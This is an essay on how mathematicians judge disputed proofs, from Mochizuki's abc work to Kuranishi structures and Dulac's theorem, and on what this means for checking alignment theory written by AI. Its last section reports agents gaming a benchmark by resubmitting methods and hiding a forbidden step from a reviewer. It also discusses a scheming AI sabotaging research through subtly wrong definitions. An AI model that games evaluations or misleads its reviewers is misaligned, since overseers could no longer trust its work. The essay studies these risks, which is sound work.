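Aberdein reconstructs the timetable, partly from Mochizuki's own account. Mochizuki submitted the papers in August 2012, and in May 2016 the journal, PRIMS, told him it would accept them with minor corrections. In December 2017 a Japanese newspaper reported that publication was close, and PRIMS stated that no journal had yet accepted them. Western mathematicians then publicly criticized the proof of Corollary 3.12. In response, the editors continued their assessment and consulted more outside experts, according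 to the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun*. PRIMS accepted the papers on 5 February 2020, announced this in April and published them in March 2021.

The editorial board set up a special committee, with a substitute editor-in-chief and without Mochizuki, to handle the conflict of interest. *Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller proof has been published (Update)* (2020) reports that the editors told the press he had recused himself, though some still wondered how the papers had passed peer review.

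Publishing in a local journal is not suspicious in itself. The computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map, appeared in the *Illinois Journal of Mathematics*, apparently so that experts would referee it. Mochizuki defended his choice of PRIMS similarly, calling it by far the most "technically qualified" journal for his papers, and perhaps the only one. In 2021 he estimated that about ten mathematicians understood his theory well enough to make independent, definitive statements about it.

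The committee kept Mochizuki out of the decision, but it could not make the referees' reasons available to others. PRIMS published the papers with a short preface and left the disputed proof almost unchanged, so a reader who couldn't follow the step in 2018 had no more help with it in 2021. Frank Calegari had predicted this in 2017, writing that journal acceptance would be "pretty much irrelevant" because someone had to be able to explain the argument. Aberdein quotes a complaint from the discussion on Calegari's blog that refereeing is supposed to make a paper readable for other professionals. If the referees didn't do this, outsiders have less reason to trust that they checked the proof properly.

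After publication, the two main services that review mathematical papers gave readers very different impressions, as anyone who knew their choice of reviewers could have guessed. zbMATH asked Scholze, who wrote that the argument for Corollary 3.12 "is not a proof". *Mathematical Reviews* asked Mohamed Saïdi, who had studied the theory with Mochizuki, and his review does not mention Scholze's objection.

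Another famous proof had a much less thorough review. In 1982 Michael Freedman proved the four-dimensional version of the Poincaré conjecture, and a journal sent his paper to one of his close associates. The associate vouched for the proof but said a full report would take many weeks, because each page was generating at least a page of notes and corrections. The journal accepted the paper without corrections. Mathematicians have still generally accepted the proof, probably because Freedman could explain it clearly in person, and a long book published in 2021 sets it out for others. So the review procedure can't be the main reason mathematicians doubt IUT.

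### When several approvals count as one

A hypothetical example shows how much the independence of referees can matter. Suppose a proof has an even chance of being correct before anyone reads it, and a referee passes 95% of correct proofs and 30% of flawed ones. Out of 100 correct and 100 flawed proofs, the referee would pass 95 correct ones and 30 flawed ones, so an approved proof has a 95/125, or 76%, chance of being correct.

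If three referees judge the proof independently, all three approve a correct proof with probability 0.95³, or about 0.857, and a flawed one with probability 0.30³, or 0.027. After three approvals, the probability that the proof is correct is

0.857 / (0.857 + 0.027) ≈ 0.97.

Suppose that the second and third referees learned the proof from the first and approve whenever the first does. Their approvals add no information, and the probability stays at 0.76. In an intermediate case, where there is a 50% chance that the referees all share one judgement and a 50% chance that they judge independently, three approvals raise the probability to about 0.85, and ten raise it no further.

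The same figures apply when verdicts conflict. This referee rejects 70% of flawed proofs but only 5% of correct ones, so a rejection is much stronger evidence than an approval. If three independent referees approve a proof and a fourth independent referee rejects it, the probability that the proof is correct is about 0.69. If the three approvals instead share one source, the probability is only 0.18.

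This result depends on the critic rarely rejecting a correct proof, which isn't always the case, as when specialists dismissed Heegner's. Suppose the critic finds the theory so unfamiliar that they would reject half of all correct proofs written in it, and 85% of flawed ones. Then a rejection that follows three dependent approvals still leaves a 0.65 probability that the proof is correct. Mochizuki's defence is, in effect, that his critics are in this position. How often a critic rejects correct proofs matters less if the critic names the step that fails and explains why, because other people can then judge the explanation directly.

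Most of the ten or so people Mochizuki considers qualified are closer to the dependent case. He spent years explaining the theory to several of them, and if one of his explanations contains a mistake, they may all have learned it. Ten such approvals therefore shouldn't count as ten separate checks.

A reader who learned a proof from its author can still give a useful verdict if they worked in a way that could have exposed a mistake. Bruce Kleiner and John Lott had Perelman's lectures to help them, but they still found false statements in his preprints because they had to work out the missing steps themselves. Project LANA's doubts deserve particular weight because learning the theory from Mochizuki's colleague should, if anything, have made its members more likely to accept the proof.

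Critics' doubts, too, count as additional evidence only when they were reached independently. The doubts of the three people who had independently written to Brian Conrad about Corollary 3.12 meet that standard, but those of a number theorist who doubts IUT only because Scholze and Stix do don't.

Peter Woit sets a similar standard for Kirti Joshi's claim to have repaired the proof. In the comments on *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)*, he sees no point in non-experts discussing it until an expert other than Joshi has gone through the proof, is convinced by it and can explain it. He hopes that a reputable journal will find willing referees. So people who gave little weight to PRIMS's decision may still value refereeing if the referees are not close to the author and someone can explain the result.

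Copies of one AI model are an even clearer case of dependence, because they have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. GPT-5 passed seven of the 48 flawed olympiad solutions, or about 15%. If five copies made mistakes at that rate independently, a majority would pass a flawed solution only about 2.5% of the time, or roughly one of the 48. But the researchers found that a majority vote over five judgements did not alleviate the problem, evidently because the model repeatedly missed some of the same errors.

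Using several different models should help more, since they are less likely to share the same weaknesses. But even unanimous approval by Grayzel's three models was wrong about one time in seven. Requiring unanimity also gave the most consistent results when he repeated the whole test four times. That consistency is useful for a benchmark, but it doesn't show that the verdicts are correct, because a grader can make the same mistakes every time.

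It's better to give the second reader a different task than to ask for another overall verdict. One reader could see only the statement of the decisive step and try to prove it, while the other looks for a counterexample. Both can still fail, but they are less likely to fail for the same reason.

### Is the dispute over IUT a deep disagreement?

Aberdein suggests that the verdicts on IUT may have failed to converge because the two sides lack a shared way to settle the matter. The philosopher Robert Fogelin called this kind of dispute a deep disagreement. Both sides may be careful, consistent and unbiased, and still fail to resolve it because their underlying principles clash. People can also argue fiercely and endlessly without disagreeing deeply, for instance because one of them is stubborn.

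Aberdein applies four conditions from the philosopher Michael Lynch. The two sides must be trying to find out the same thing. They must hold different principles about how to find it out, and those principles could lead them to incompatible beliefs. They must share no further principle that would settle the question. Finally, each side must be unable to defend its own principle without assuming it.

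He argues that the dispute over IUT meets all four. Both sides want to know whether the papers prove the abc conjecture, but they disagree about who is qualified to judge. Mochizuki relies on the small group who have studied his theory in depth, while his critics rely on Scholze's general expertise in number theory. Each choice makes sense only to someone who already agrees with that side about which expertise is relevant.

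Aberdein argues that neither peer review nor formalization can settle the dispute. People who doubt that only Mochizuki's circle is qualified to judge the proof have little reason to accept the journal's verdict. And he thinks anyone who formalized the proof would first have to resolve the disagreement about whether the copies in the theory are interchangeable.

This account explains why the argument has become personal. Mochizuki thinks Scholze stopped studying the theory too early and then attacked it recklessly, while Scholze thinks Mochizuki has persisted too long and won't admit a mistake. Aberdein also cites Colin Rittberg's finding that each side wants the other to show more humility. The critics want Mochizuki to admit that his explanations have failed, and he wants them to admit that they haven't understood the theory.

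Many mathematicians think the proof simply has an ordinary gap that its author has not repaired. A commenter on Woit's blog who posts as DL objects to presenting the matter as a question of philosophy. DL reports pointing out eight to ten serious errors in other people's papers over ten years. The authors typically thought for a couple of days that DL had misunderstood, then agreed that there was a gap, tried for a couple of months to fix it, and withdrew the claim.

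On this view, IUT is unusual only because Mochizuki has not taken the second step. His persistence does not make the disagreement deep. Vladimir Voevodsky took fifteen years to accept that his theorem with Mikhail Kapranov was false, and he did so without anyone changing their standards of proof.

The ordinary explanation fits the mathematics better. Mochizuki and his critics use the same logic, and Aberdein himself calls it a matter of fact whether the simplified theory is faithful to the original. He also quotes David Roberts, who pointed out in 2019 that Mochizuki's proof might contain an ordinary gap even if Scholze and Stix were wrong, and that finding it would take careful study and ideally rewriting the proof in more standard language. Project LANA has since done much of that work, and a proof of the equation it reached would convince people who disagree about who the experts are.

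Aberdein's argument about formalization is also too strong. The two sides don't have to agree about the copies before someone writes the proof in Lean. That person could follow Mochizuki, keep every copy separate and check whether the inequality follows. Both sides would have to accept a successful result, so they share a standard, though a failed attempt would leave the dispute open.

Lynch's conditions describe onlookers' position much better. Someone who can't follow the theory has to choose which experts to believe, and any reason for preferring one group may already assume an answer to the question. That is a good reason to be cautious, but not to treat the two positions as equally well supported. Anyone who claims a proof has to justify each step, so the abc conjecture remains unproved for as long as competent readers who have made a serious effort cannot derive Corollary 3.12 from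 Theorem 3.11.

Aberdein recommends patience, since mathematicians have no deadline for reaching a verdict and the embarrassment of a disputed publication doesn't get worse with time. Patience is easier for people who only want to know whether the abc conjecture is true than for those who need it in their own proofs.

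## Building on a theory whose foundations are disputed

People who need a theorem can't always wait for experts to agree about its proof. Little work depended on IUT, so number theorists could mostly ignore it. In other fields, researchers built on a theory for decades before anyone had secured its foundations. Kevin Buzzard, interviewed for Vice's *Um teórico de números teme que toda a matemática já publicada esteja errada*, describes how this can happen. A new proof may cite twenty papers, one of them containing a thousand pages of dense argument, and readers trust the long paper because a respected mathematician has used it. If each of the twenty independently had a 1% chance of a serious error, the chance of at least one such error would be about 18%. The harm depends on whether the error makes a theorem false or only leaves it without a proof.

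### The Italian school of algebraic geometry

Between about 1885 and 1935, Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques, Francesco Severi and their colleagues in Italy classified algebraic surfaces, the two-dimensional shapes that polynomial equations define. They often worked out what happens when figures are in general position and assumed that special positions follow the same pattern. For example, a line that crosses a parabola twice still meets it twice after moving to become a tangent, if we count the point of contact twice. In harder cases it was unclear how many times to count a point, and the Italians relied on trained intuition.

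The Italian geometers' intuition was good enough to get the classification of algebraic surfaces right, but some of their later theorems were false. In 1946 Severi published an argument that a surface of degree six has at most 52 nodes, which are points where the surface looks like two cones meeting at their tips. In 1996 Wolf Barth constructed a surface of degree six with 65 nodes.

Other theorems were true, but their proofs were wrong. Enriques and Severi claimed to have proved, using only algebraic geometry, that two ways of measuring a surface's "irregularity" always agree. Henri Poincaré proved this using calculus in 1910, but nobody could complete the algebraic proofs. In 1955 Jun-ichi Igusa found a surface for which the two measures differ, in a number system where adding 1 to itself enough times gives 0. A purely algebraic proof therefore has to use some fact that fails in such systems.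 Mathematicians did not find such a proof until the 1960s.

By then others had rebuilt the whole subject. Oscar Zariski, who had studied with Castelnuovo in Rome, tried to set out the school's proofs in a 1935 book and became convinced that they needed new foundations. He built these from modern algebra. André Weil needed a reliable way to count intersections for one of his own proofs, and published a theory of them in 1946. From the late 1950s Alexander Grothendieck replaced both systems with a more general one. In the 1960s Kunihiko Kodaira and Igor Shafarevich's Moscow seminar re-proved the classification of surfaces by modern methods. This classification, the school's main achievement, survived, but sorting the school's true theorems from its false ones took about thirty years because both had the same sort of proof.

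### The classification of finite simple groups

The proof of the classification of finite simple groups used rigorous methods, but it was so long that nobody noticed for years that a part was missing. According to the theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of a few infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. The proof fills more than 10,000 pages in some 500 articles by about a hundred authors.

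Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated the work, declared the classification complete in 1983. He believed that Geoffrey Mason had dealt with the quasithin groups, which are comparatively small groups that resemble groups of matrices over number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0. But Mason's manuscript of about 800 pages was incomplete, and he never published it. Some specialists learned of this, while other mathematicians kept citing the classification as a theorem. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published a proof of the quasithin case in 2004, in two volumes totaling more than 1,200 pages. In 2008 Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon filled a smaller gap, a case people had overlooked because of a miscalculation about one of the sporadic groups.

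Mathematicians typically use the classification by checking a property for each group on the list. For instance, they have shown this way that a group of permutations of a finite set must contain at least half of all the permutations if it can send any six objects to any other six in any order. If a new group had turned up in the quasithin case, they would have had to check it against each such theorem, but most of the earlier work would have remained useful.

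Probably nobody has read the whole original proof. Only a handful of specialists, including Aschbacher, Smith, Solomon and Richard Lyons, have known it well enough to say how the parts fit together. Gorenstein, Lyons and Solomon began a second-generation proof in the 1980s, partly because these specialists were aging and few younger people were learning the subject. This newer proof reached its tenth volume in 2023 and relies on Aschbacher and Smith's work for the quasithin case. Axiom's formal proof would let many more people vouch for the theorem, once somebody has checked the thousands of lines of definitions behind its statement.

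### Counting curves in symplectic geometry

Symplectic geometry developed from the mathematics of motion, which describes a system by its positions and momenta together. In the mid-1960s Vladimir Arnold conjectured that certain transformations of symplectic spaces must leave more points fixed than general topology requires. The most promising way to prove this was to count special curves, but the count is meaningful only if certain intersections are clean. For example, a graph that runs along the horizontal axis for a stretch meets it at infinitely many points. The usual remedy is to shift the graph slightly so that it crosses the axis at separate points, which can be counted. Quanta Magazine's *A Fight to Fix Geometry's Foundations* (2017) explains that geometers could not shift everything at once in Arnold's problem, so they had to shift each region separately and then fit the regions together.

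Symmetry can also rule out every shift. For example, a function that has to stay the same when we reverse its sign can only be zero. In a paper first posted in 1996, Kenji Fukaya and Kaoru Ono got round this by letting a shift take several values at once, such as +1 and −1, each counting for half. They called their system for fitting the regions together a Kuranishi structure, and claimed to have used it to prove the Arnold conjecture.

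Few people could read the paper, and others avoided it because they had heard it was difficult. Fukaya lectured and wrote about the method for years without much success. Most geometers worked only on spaces where they did not need it, which was sensible for each of them but, in Mohammed Abouzaid's view, bad for the subject. By the late 2000s they were running out of problems that did not require it.

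Dusa McDuff wrote a survey in 1999 that relied on a similar method by Gang Liu and Gang Tian. After Katrin Wehrheim lectured on errors in these foundations in 2009, McDuff decided to correct what she could. McDuff and Wehrheim (2012) took more than 160 pages in *Smooth Kuranishi atlases with trivial isotropy* to work out a simple case in which the symmetry problem does not arise. They argued nobody had shown that the regions fit together into a space where counting makes sense.

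Correct pieces can give a wrong count if we glue them together wrongly. For example, the function f(x) = x is zero once on the number line. If we take two copies of the line, each with this function, and glue them together at every point except 0, the resulting line has two points at 0. The function is zero at both, so we count one solution twice. Checking each copy separately would not reveal the mistake. McDuff and Wehrheim also found that the original paper limited the size of a shift to a tenth of a number that nobody had shown to be greater than zero.

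They put their questions to Fukaya's group in an online discussion, and the replies grew into several papers. In one of these, *Technical details on Kuranishi structure and virtual fundamental chain* (2012), Fukaya, Oh and colleagues conceded that the early papers contained inaccuracies, which they said they had corrected in a later book. They maintained that other mathematicians could safely use the method as a "black-box", and complained that public criticism of it had made it harder for young mathematicians to publish.

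Fukaya still thought nothing had been missing from the 1996 paper. Abouzaid thought one of its definitions had a gap that two or three rounds of good refereeing would have removed. Helmut Hofer thought the approach worked but needed much more explanation, and he took the length of the replies as evidence of that need.

By 2017 geometers considered the problems fixed. They had three ways of doing the count: the improved Kuranishi structures, Hofer's system of "polyfolds", and a more algebraic method from John Pardon's doctoral thesis. The International Mathematical Union's *Fields Medals 2026* (2026) mentions this work in the official citation for Pardon's medal. Yakov Eliashberg says in Quanta Magazine's *The Quietest Mathematician Has Always Been Worth Listening To* (2026) that parts of the field now rest on Pardon's machinery. Fukaya and Ono's main idea survived, but for about fifteen years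 most people could not use it with confidence.

### A century of Dulac's theorem

Dulac's theorem concerns motion in the plane, where two polynomials in x and y give the rates at which x and y change. A limit cycle is a closed path with no other closed paths close to it. For example, the system

dx/dt = x − y − x(x² + y²), dy/dt = x + y − y(x² + y²)

has one, the circle of radius 1. A point at distance r from the centre moves outwards at the rate r(1 − r²), so it drifts towards the circle from either side. In 1923 Henri Dulac claimed to prove that any such system has only finitely many limit cycles.

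If there were infinitely many limit cycles, they would have to crowd together somewhere. The hard case is when they crowd towards a polycycle, a loop made of points at rest and paths joining them. Suppose we start at a small distance x from the loop, follow the motion round once and arrive at a distance Δ(x). Our path is closed exactly when Δ(x) = x. Dulac found a series that approximates Δ(x) better and better as x shrinks. For example, if the series shows that Δ(x) − x is roughly 3x², the difference is positive for every small x, and there are no closed paths near the loop. If the series consists of x alone, Dulac concluded that Δ(x) is exactly x, in which case every nearby path is closed and none is a limit cycle.

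This last conclusion does not follow. The function

x + e^(−1/x) sin(1/x)

has the series x, because e^(−1/x) shrinks faster than any power of x. But it equals x at infinitely many points: 1/π, 1/(2π), 1/(3π) and so on. Nobody had noticed the gap for 58 years when Yulij Ilyashenko found it in 1981, while lecturing on the problem. He and Jean Écalle independently published new proofs in 1991 and 1992, each hundreds of pages long. The survey *Limit cycles of planar vector fields* (2018) reflects the confidence of the time, calling Dulac's argument right in principle and "just" incomplete.

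Then, at a conference in 2021, Ilyashenko announced that he had found a flaw in his own proof. Yeung (2024), in *On the monograph "Finiteness Theorems for limit cycles"*, reports another flaw and gives an explicit counterexample to a claim the proof needs. In both places, the difficulty is showing that the approximation to Δ(x) − x has a leading term, so that the difference cannot keep changing sign. The expression x² cos(ln x), for example, changes sign infinitely often as x approaches 0.

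Yeung concludes that nobody can fill in Ilyashenko's proof without overcoming further difficulties. But he confirmed another important part of it, that Dulac's inference is valid for the more detailed approximations Ilyashenko used. Nobody has questioned Ilyashenko's earlier proof for loops whose rest points are all hyperbolic, the simplest kind.

Écalle's proof has no known error, but other mathematicians have not fully understood it. Yeung conjectures, half-jokingly but with an accurate sense of the theorem's status, that someone can work the text out into a fully detailed proof without additional difficulties. Palma-Márquez and Yeung say in *A Maximum Modulus Theorem for functions admitting Stokes phenomena* (2024) that most specialists are far from fully understanding either proof, and they prove the theorem for some further loops.

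Yeung thinks that having two proofs made matters worse. Nearly everyone assumed the problem was solved, so work on it almost stopped and partial results got less attention than they deserved. More than a century after Dulac's paper, the full theorem still has no proof that experts have checked.

### Jaffe and Quinn against Thurston

Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had warned of this effect in 1993, in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. Physicists were then giving mathematicians many striking ideas without proofs. Jaffe and Quinn welcomed such speculation, which they called "theoretical mathematics", provided that authors labelled it. They thought that when an author announces a theorem without a full proof, the author takes most of the credit, others have little reason to finish the work, and students can't tell which results they can rely on. They wanted authors to call unproved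 statements conjectures and a large share of the credit to go to whoever proved them.

The Italian school was one of their cautionary examples. Another was William Thurston, who had announced a theorem about the geometry of a large class of three-dimensional spaces without publishing a complete proof. They thought his claim had become an obstacle to other people's research.

In his 1994 reply, *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston argued that mathematicians should measure progress by how much better people understand mathematics, and that they share much of this understanding in conversation and lectures. As a young man he had quickly proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and had written them up in the usual compressed style. Within a few years most people had left the subject, because they believed he was about to finish it and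 found his papers hard to learn from. To avoid repeating this with three-dimensional spaces, he circulated lecture notes, taught people his way of thinking and left them theorems to prove. The field grew, and others later wrote out full proofs of the result he had announced.

The histories of symplectic geometry and Dulac's theorem support Jaffe and Quinn's account of the incentives. When McDuff and Wehrheim repaired the foundations of symplectic geometry, Fukaya said that their papers contained no significant new ideas. Jaffe and Quinn expected people who complete somebody else's proof to get this kind of reception. But labelling incomplete results as conjectures would not have helped much in either case, because Fukaya, Écalle and Ilyashenko believed that their proofs were complete.

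Thurston's approach deals with a different part of the problem. If many people understand an idea, some of them can repair a faulty proof without the author's help. But this depends on the author's ability to teach, and Fukaya also tried for years to explain his method. An author can use both remedies by sharing an unfinished theory widely and saying exactly which parts lack proofs.

### Keeping track of what depends on what

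The simplest way to use an unproved statement safely is to write it into the theorem as an assumption, as Dupuy and Hilado did with Corollary 3.12. The theorem then remains correct even if the assumption is false. Conditional results can also test the assumption, because if one of them implies something false, the assumption must be false.

Occasionally, two conditional results give an unconditional one. Number theorists use the class number to measure how badly unique factorization fails in a number system. Gauss expected it to grow without limit for the systems built from square roots of negative numbers. Erich Hecke showed that it does if a generalized form of the Riemann hypothesis is true. In 1934 Hans Heilbronn, building on work by Max Deuring, showed that it also does if the hypothesis is false. Mathematicians therefore knew that Gauss was right before the proof of 2026.

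A conditional result helps only if its assumption has a clear meaning. McDuff and Wehrheim first asked Fukaya's group for the exact definition of a Kuranishi structure, because they considered the earlier definitions inconsistent. Someone who had written "assume that this space has a Kuranishi structure" would have had to rewrite the theorem as well as wait for a proof.

Authors can also say what their work does not depend on. *A note on Hilbert 16th Problem* (2024) mentions the possible gap in Ilyashenko's proof and states that its own results do not use the finiteness theorems. A sentence like this saves readers from tracing the references themselves if the gap proves fatal.

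In a large theory, it helps to list the statements others will need separately from their proofs. Fukaya's group did this in *Kuranishi structure, Pseudo-holomorphic curve, and Virtual fundamental chain* (2015), which offers a package of results that people can quote directly. Hofer wants the parts of symplectic geometry to fit together like Lego pieces. If two foundations support the same list of statements, a geometer who loses confidence in one can switch to the other without rewriting the work that relies on those statements.

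Another independent proof of a theorem protects against error only if people check it. The three methods in symplectic geometry have different groups of users, who would probably notice if the results disagreed. Écalle and Ilyashenko also worked independently, but both used Dulac's basic strategy, and hardly anyone mastered either proof. Having two proofs therefore made other mathematicians more confident than they should have been.

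### The Stacks Project in Lean

Algebraic geometry, which once had the least reliable foundations, now has one of the largest shared reference works in mathematics. Johan de Jong of Columbia University started the Stacks Project in 2005 as an open online text that builds the subject up from basic algebra. In November 2026 Axiom announced that its AI agents had formalized the Stacks Project. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the agents turned about 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean.

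A proof assistant is particularly useful for a text like this, where each result relies on many earlier ones. If an early lemma lacks a condition, every later proof that uses it may need fixing, and Lean will reject the ones that no longer work. Ashvin Swaminathan of Axiom says that researchers who wanted to check new algebraic geometry in Lean previously had little to build on.

Mehta does not say how many errors the original text contained, although that number would be the best evidence of how far mathematicians can trust a carefully maintained reference work. It cannot be inferred from a successful formalization, because an agent can replace a faulty proof or add a missing condition to a slightly false statement and still produce correct Lean code. To learn how reliable the text was, someone would have to list every change and record whether it corrected a misprint, filled a gap or replaced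 a false statement.

The Stacks Project had reached 7,300 pages when Columbia News reported on it, and de Jong still had errors to fix and definitions to make consistent. In *Updated again*, on the project's blog, he ranks reports of mathematical errors as the most valuable comments, followed by reports of steps the reader does not understand. More than 600 people had contributed by June 2024, when de Jong (2024) announced in *Updated Stacks Project* that he had gone through all the comments. The Italian school's readers had no such routine for finding and correcting mistakes.

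SLMath's *Building the Mathematical Library of the Future* notes that human experts still have to check formal definitions, and this applies to the definitions in Axiom's code. For the Stacks Project, they can at least compare each definition with a written one that geometers have used for years.

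## What carries over to alignment theory written by AI

Alignment theorists have no long-established text like the Stacks Project to compare a new definition against. If an AI system writes them a theory of safe agents, they will have to judge its definitions as well as its proofs. The plan to leave such theory to AI assistants therefore assumes that judging a theory is easier than writing one. Mathematicians' experience supports this assumption fairly well for proofs but much less for definitions.

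### Is judging research easier than producing it?

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022) that evaluation is easier than generation in many fields. He later said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, that this includes alignment research.

Leike argues that work is often easier to evaluate than to produce. Football fans can see which team is winning without being able to play at that level, and shoppers can compare phones they could never build. Most computer scientists think that solutions to many problems in NP are easier to check than to find. Leike's most relevant example is academic research. He estimates that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, takes more than 1,000 hours, and reviewing it takes about twelve. Yet when the organizers sent the same papers to two separate committees, the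 committees made the same decision on 77% of them.

This figure is less impressive than it looks. Suppose each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100. Two committees choosing at random would still agree on 62 or 63 papers, mostly because both would reject most of them. If they disagree on 23, each has accepted 11 or 12 papers that the other rejected, which is almost half of its 25. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) discuss the same experiment in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* and conclude that conference review is a weak measure of research quality.

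The comparison with NP is also weaker than it seems, because NP contains, by definition, only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Anyone can confirm that a particular choice of true and false values satisfies a k-SAT formula, but nobody knows a quick general way to confirm that no choice does. Someone who wants to rely on a theory faces the harder kind of question, because they need to know that it has no fatal flaw. A person can check whether a flaw found by an AI reviewer is real, but has nothing to check if the reviewer reports that it found none.

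Leike acknowledged exceptions. For example, encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but telling whether some encrypted data is a picture of a dog is very hard. He thought alignment research was unlikely to be an exception, and added that if it were, human researchers would be in trouble too, because anyone who found a good solution could not convince others to use it.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, thought the opposite was more likely. He replied that people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws. He added that formalizing such an argument is difficult and doesn't help much, because people still need an informal argument that the formal concepts match the ones they care about.

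Another participant objected that at every stage, recognizing good work is easier than producing it. It is easier to recognize a good cipher than to design one, and easier to recognize a good objection to a formal definition than to think of it. Dai replied that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took, at a guess, perhaps a tenth of the effort already spent learning to recognize a good cipher, for instance by discovering the attacks it would have to resist. Nobody has yet proved that AES is secure.

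How hard a new result is to judge depends partly on what reviewers already know. Reviewers can judge a new cipher with little effort because others have spent decades learning how ciphers fail. Number theorists could judge Yitang Zhang's proof in weeks because they already knew which estimate was missing. Alignment theorists would have to judge the first AI-written theories while still learning how such theories fail.

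The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks that plausible but wrong work is more likely to lead to disaster than deliberate deception by AI systems. Abram Demski's *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025) quotes his scenario, in which a company builds an AI system that speeds up research and asks it how to make a superintelligence safe. The answer looks fine at first glance, but nobody can test it without building the superintelligence, and the company's researchers have only worked on weaker systems. They adopt the answer, build more powerful AI and discover too late, if at all, that they haven't solved the problem.

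Demski, who works on alignment theory, had seen a mild version of this. When he asked AI systems to solve technical problems, they gave him plausible proofs that assumed what they were supposed to prove, and as the models improved, he took longer to find the error. Proof assistants can catch this kind of error, and Demski already planned to ask for machine-checkable proofs if he could no longer find the errors himself.

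A commenter objected that an AI system whose ideas don't work would be no better at improving itself than at making itself safe. Demski answered that developers can quickly test whether a change makes a system more capable, and discard the changes that don't. Mistakes about long-term effects are more likely to go uncorrected, because nobody notices them in time.

Kirgis and colleagues tested how well AI systems produce research and how well they judge it. They gave the research question from each of two unpublished papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model and additional computing for experiments. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given unfamiliar kinds of data. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the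 agents' work as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents also had an AI reviewer, which rejected every draft over about fifteen rounds. It raised many of the objections the human graders later made, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

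This gives Leike only limited support. The AI reviewer found faults that the AI author failed to correct, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. The graders also recognized that the agents' work was faulty, but they were unusually well prepared. They had spent months on the same questions, knew that an AI system had written the papers, and were judging experiments rather than theory. Nobody grading a new theory of safe agents would have already worked out the answer.

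### Judging the work and judging its author

A reader can judge whether a new string theory textbook is accurate by checking its contents or by finding out who wrote it and how. Carlsmith calls the first output-focused evaluation and the second process-focused evaluation, and notes that people usually combine them. Mathematicians combine the two when they consider an author's record before reading a proof. A Lean proof comes closest to an exception, since a reader can accept it without trusting Alpöge or Claude. For the same reason, Leike suggested a theorem prover as an example of an AI assistant that would be useful and fairly safe.

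Researchers can judge an AI system as an author by examining its internal workings. They can also study how it behaves where they can check its answers, and predict from this how it will behave where they can't. Leike was wary of relying on such predictions, and wrote that developers who stop evaluating what their systems do are "flying blind" because they cannot notice when the predictions fail.

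The author matters less when people can judge the work directly. Carlsmith thinks this is easiest when success means raising a number, harder in ordinary science, where people have to interpret experiments, and hardest in what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy, where they can only think and argue. Formal alignment theory has theorems, but it belongs partly with conceptual research because, as Carlsmith observes, much of its intended contribution is the formalization itself.

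Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied the kind of research that is easiest to judge. They picked ten faults that have public tests, such as deception and making claims that a source does not support. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 then devised training methods to reduce each fault in a small language model.

A method's score on a test was the fraction of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. For example, a method that raised a model from 0.6 to 0.8 on a test with a maximum of 1 would have closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over several tests. That mean is zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent could not succeed by concentrating on one test while neglecting the others.

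For every fault, the agents' top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The researchers worked on seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the researchers' best on all seven.

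That comparison favours the agents because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random noise, the highest score would still be about two and a half standard deviations above the average.

The agents succeeded at a task where people had chosen the tests that defined success. Theorists have no such test of whether a definition of safety is right. Even though the tests were fixed, Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 runs they monitored, and they excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and others hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer.

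Carlsmith hopes that developers can automate experimental research first and use it to find better ways of judging conceptual research. For instance, they might test whether people judge a difficult argument more accurately when AI systems break it into small questions. He is unsure how much this would help. A huge team of ordinary online workers probably couldn't evaluate new work in string theory, however finely someone divided the task.

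Judging the author helps least when the author is trying to mislead. An AI system with hidden aims might behave well whenever it suspects a test, so people would have to rely almost entirely on judging its work. Carlsmith asks whether a team of Einsteins could have deliberately led physics astray while other physicists watched for sabotage. He leaves this open but thinks experiments and formal methods leave much less room for sabotage than verbal argument does. An AI author trying to mislead readers would therefore do better to choose a subtly wrong definition than to write a false proof.

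### Why a theory of safety is harder to judge than a proof

Both sides in the dispute over IUT agree on what the abc conjecture says, and people who argue about which Navier–Stokes problem OpenAI solved can consult an official text. A theory of safe agents, by contrast, supplies its own definition of "safe". If that definition leaves out a danger, a developer who relies on the theory may release a dangerous system even though every theorem is true. Referees who save time by going straight to the hardest part of a proof may miss such a flaw, because the decisive step may be an early definition that looks too obvious to question.

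A theory can also have sensible definitions but assume something that isn't true of real systems. For example, Alex Turner and colleagues proved that most rearrangements of a goal favour keeping options open, but their theorem doesn't cover how training gives a system its goals. Anyone who reads the theorem as giving the probability that a trained system will seek power is assuming that training picks among the rearrangements more or less at random, which could be false even though the proof is correct.

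These doubts compound. Suppose a reader is 99.9% sure that a proof is correct. If it is, they are 90% sure that its definitions capture the danger, and if both are true, they are 90% sure that its assumptions hold for the system in question. The chance that the developer can rely on the theory is then about 81%. A Lean check that removed all doubt about the proof would raise this by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

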